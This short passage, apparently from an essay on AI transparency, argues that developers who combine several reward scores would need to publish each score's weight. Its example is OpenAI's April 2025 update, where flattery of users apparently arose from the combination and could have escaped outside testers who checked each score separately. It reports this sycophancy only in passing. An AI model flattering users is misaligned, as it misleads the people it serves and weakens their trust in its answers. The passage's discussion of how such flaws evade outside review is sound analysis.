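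Commercial developers often combine several scores, so they would also have to publish the weight given to each. An outsider who had tested each of OpenAI's scores separately before the April 2025 update could have missed the flattery, because it seems to have come from combining them.
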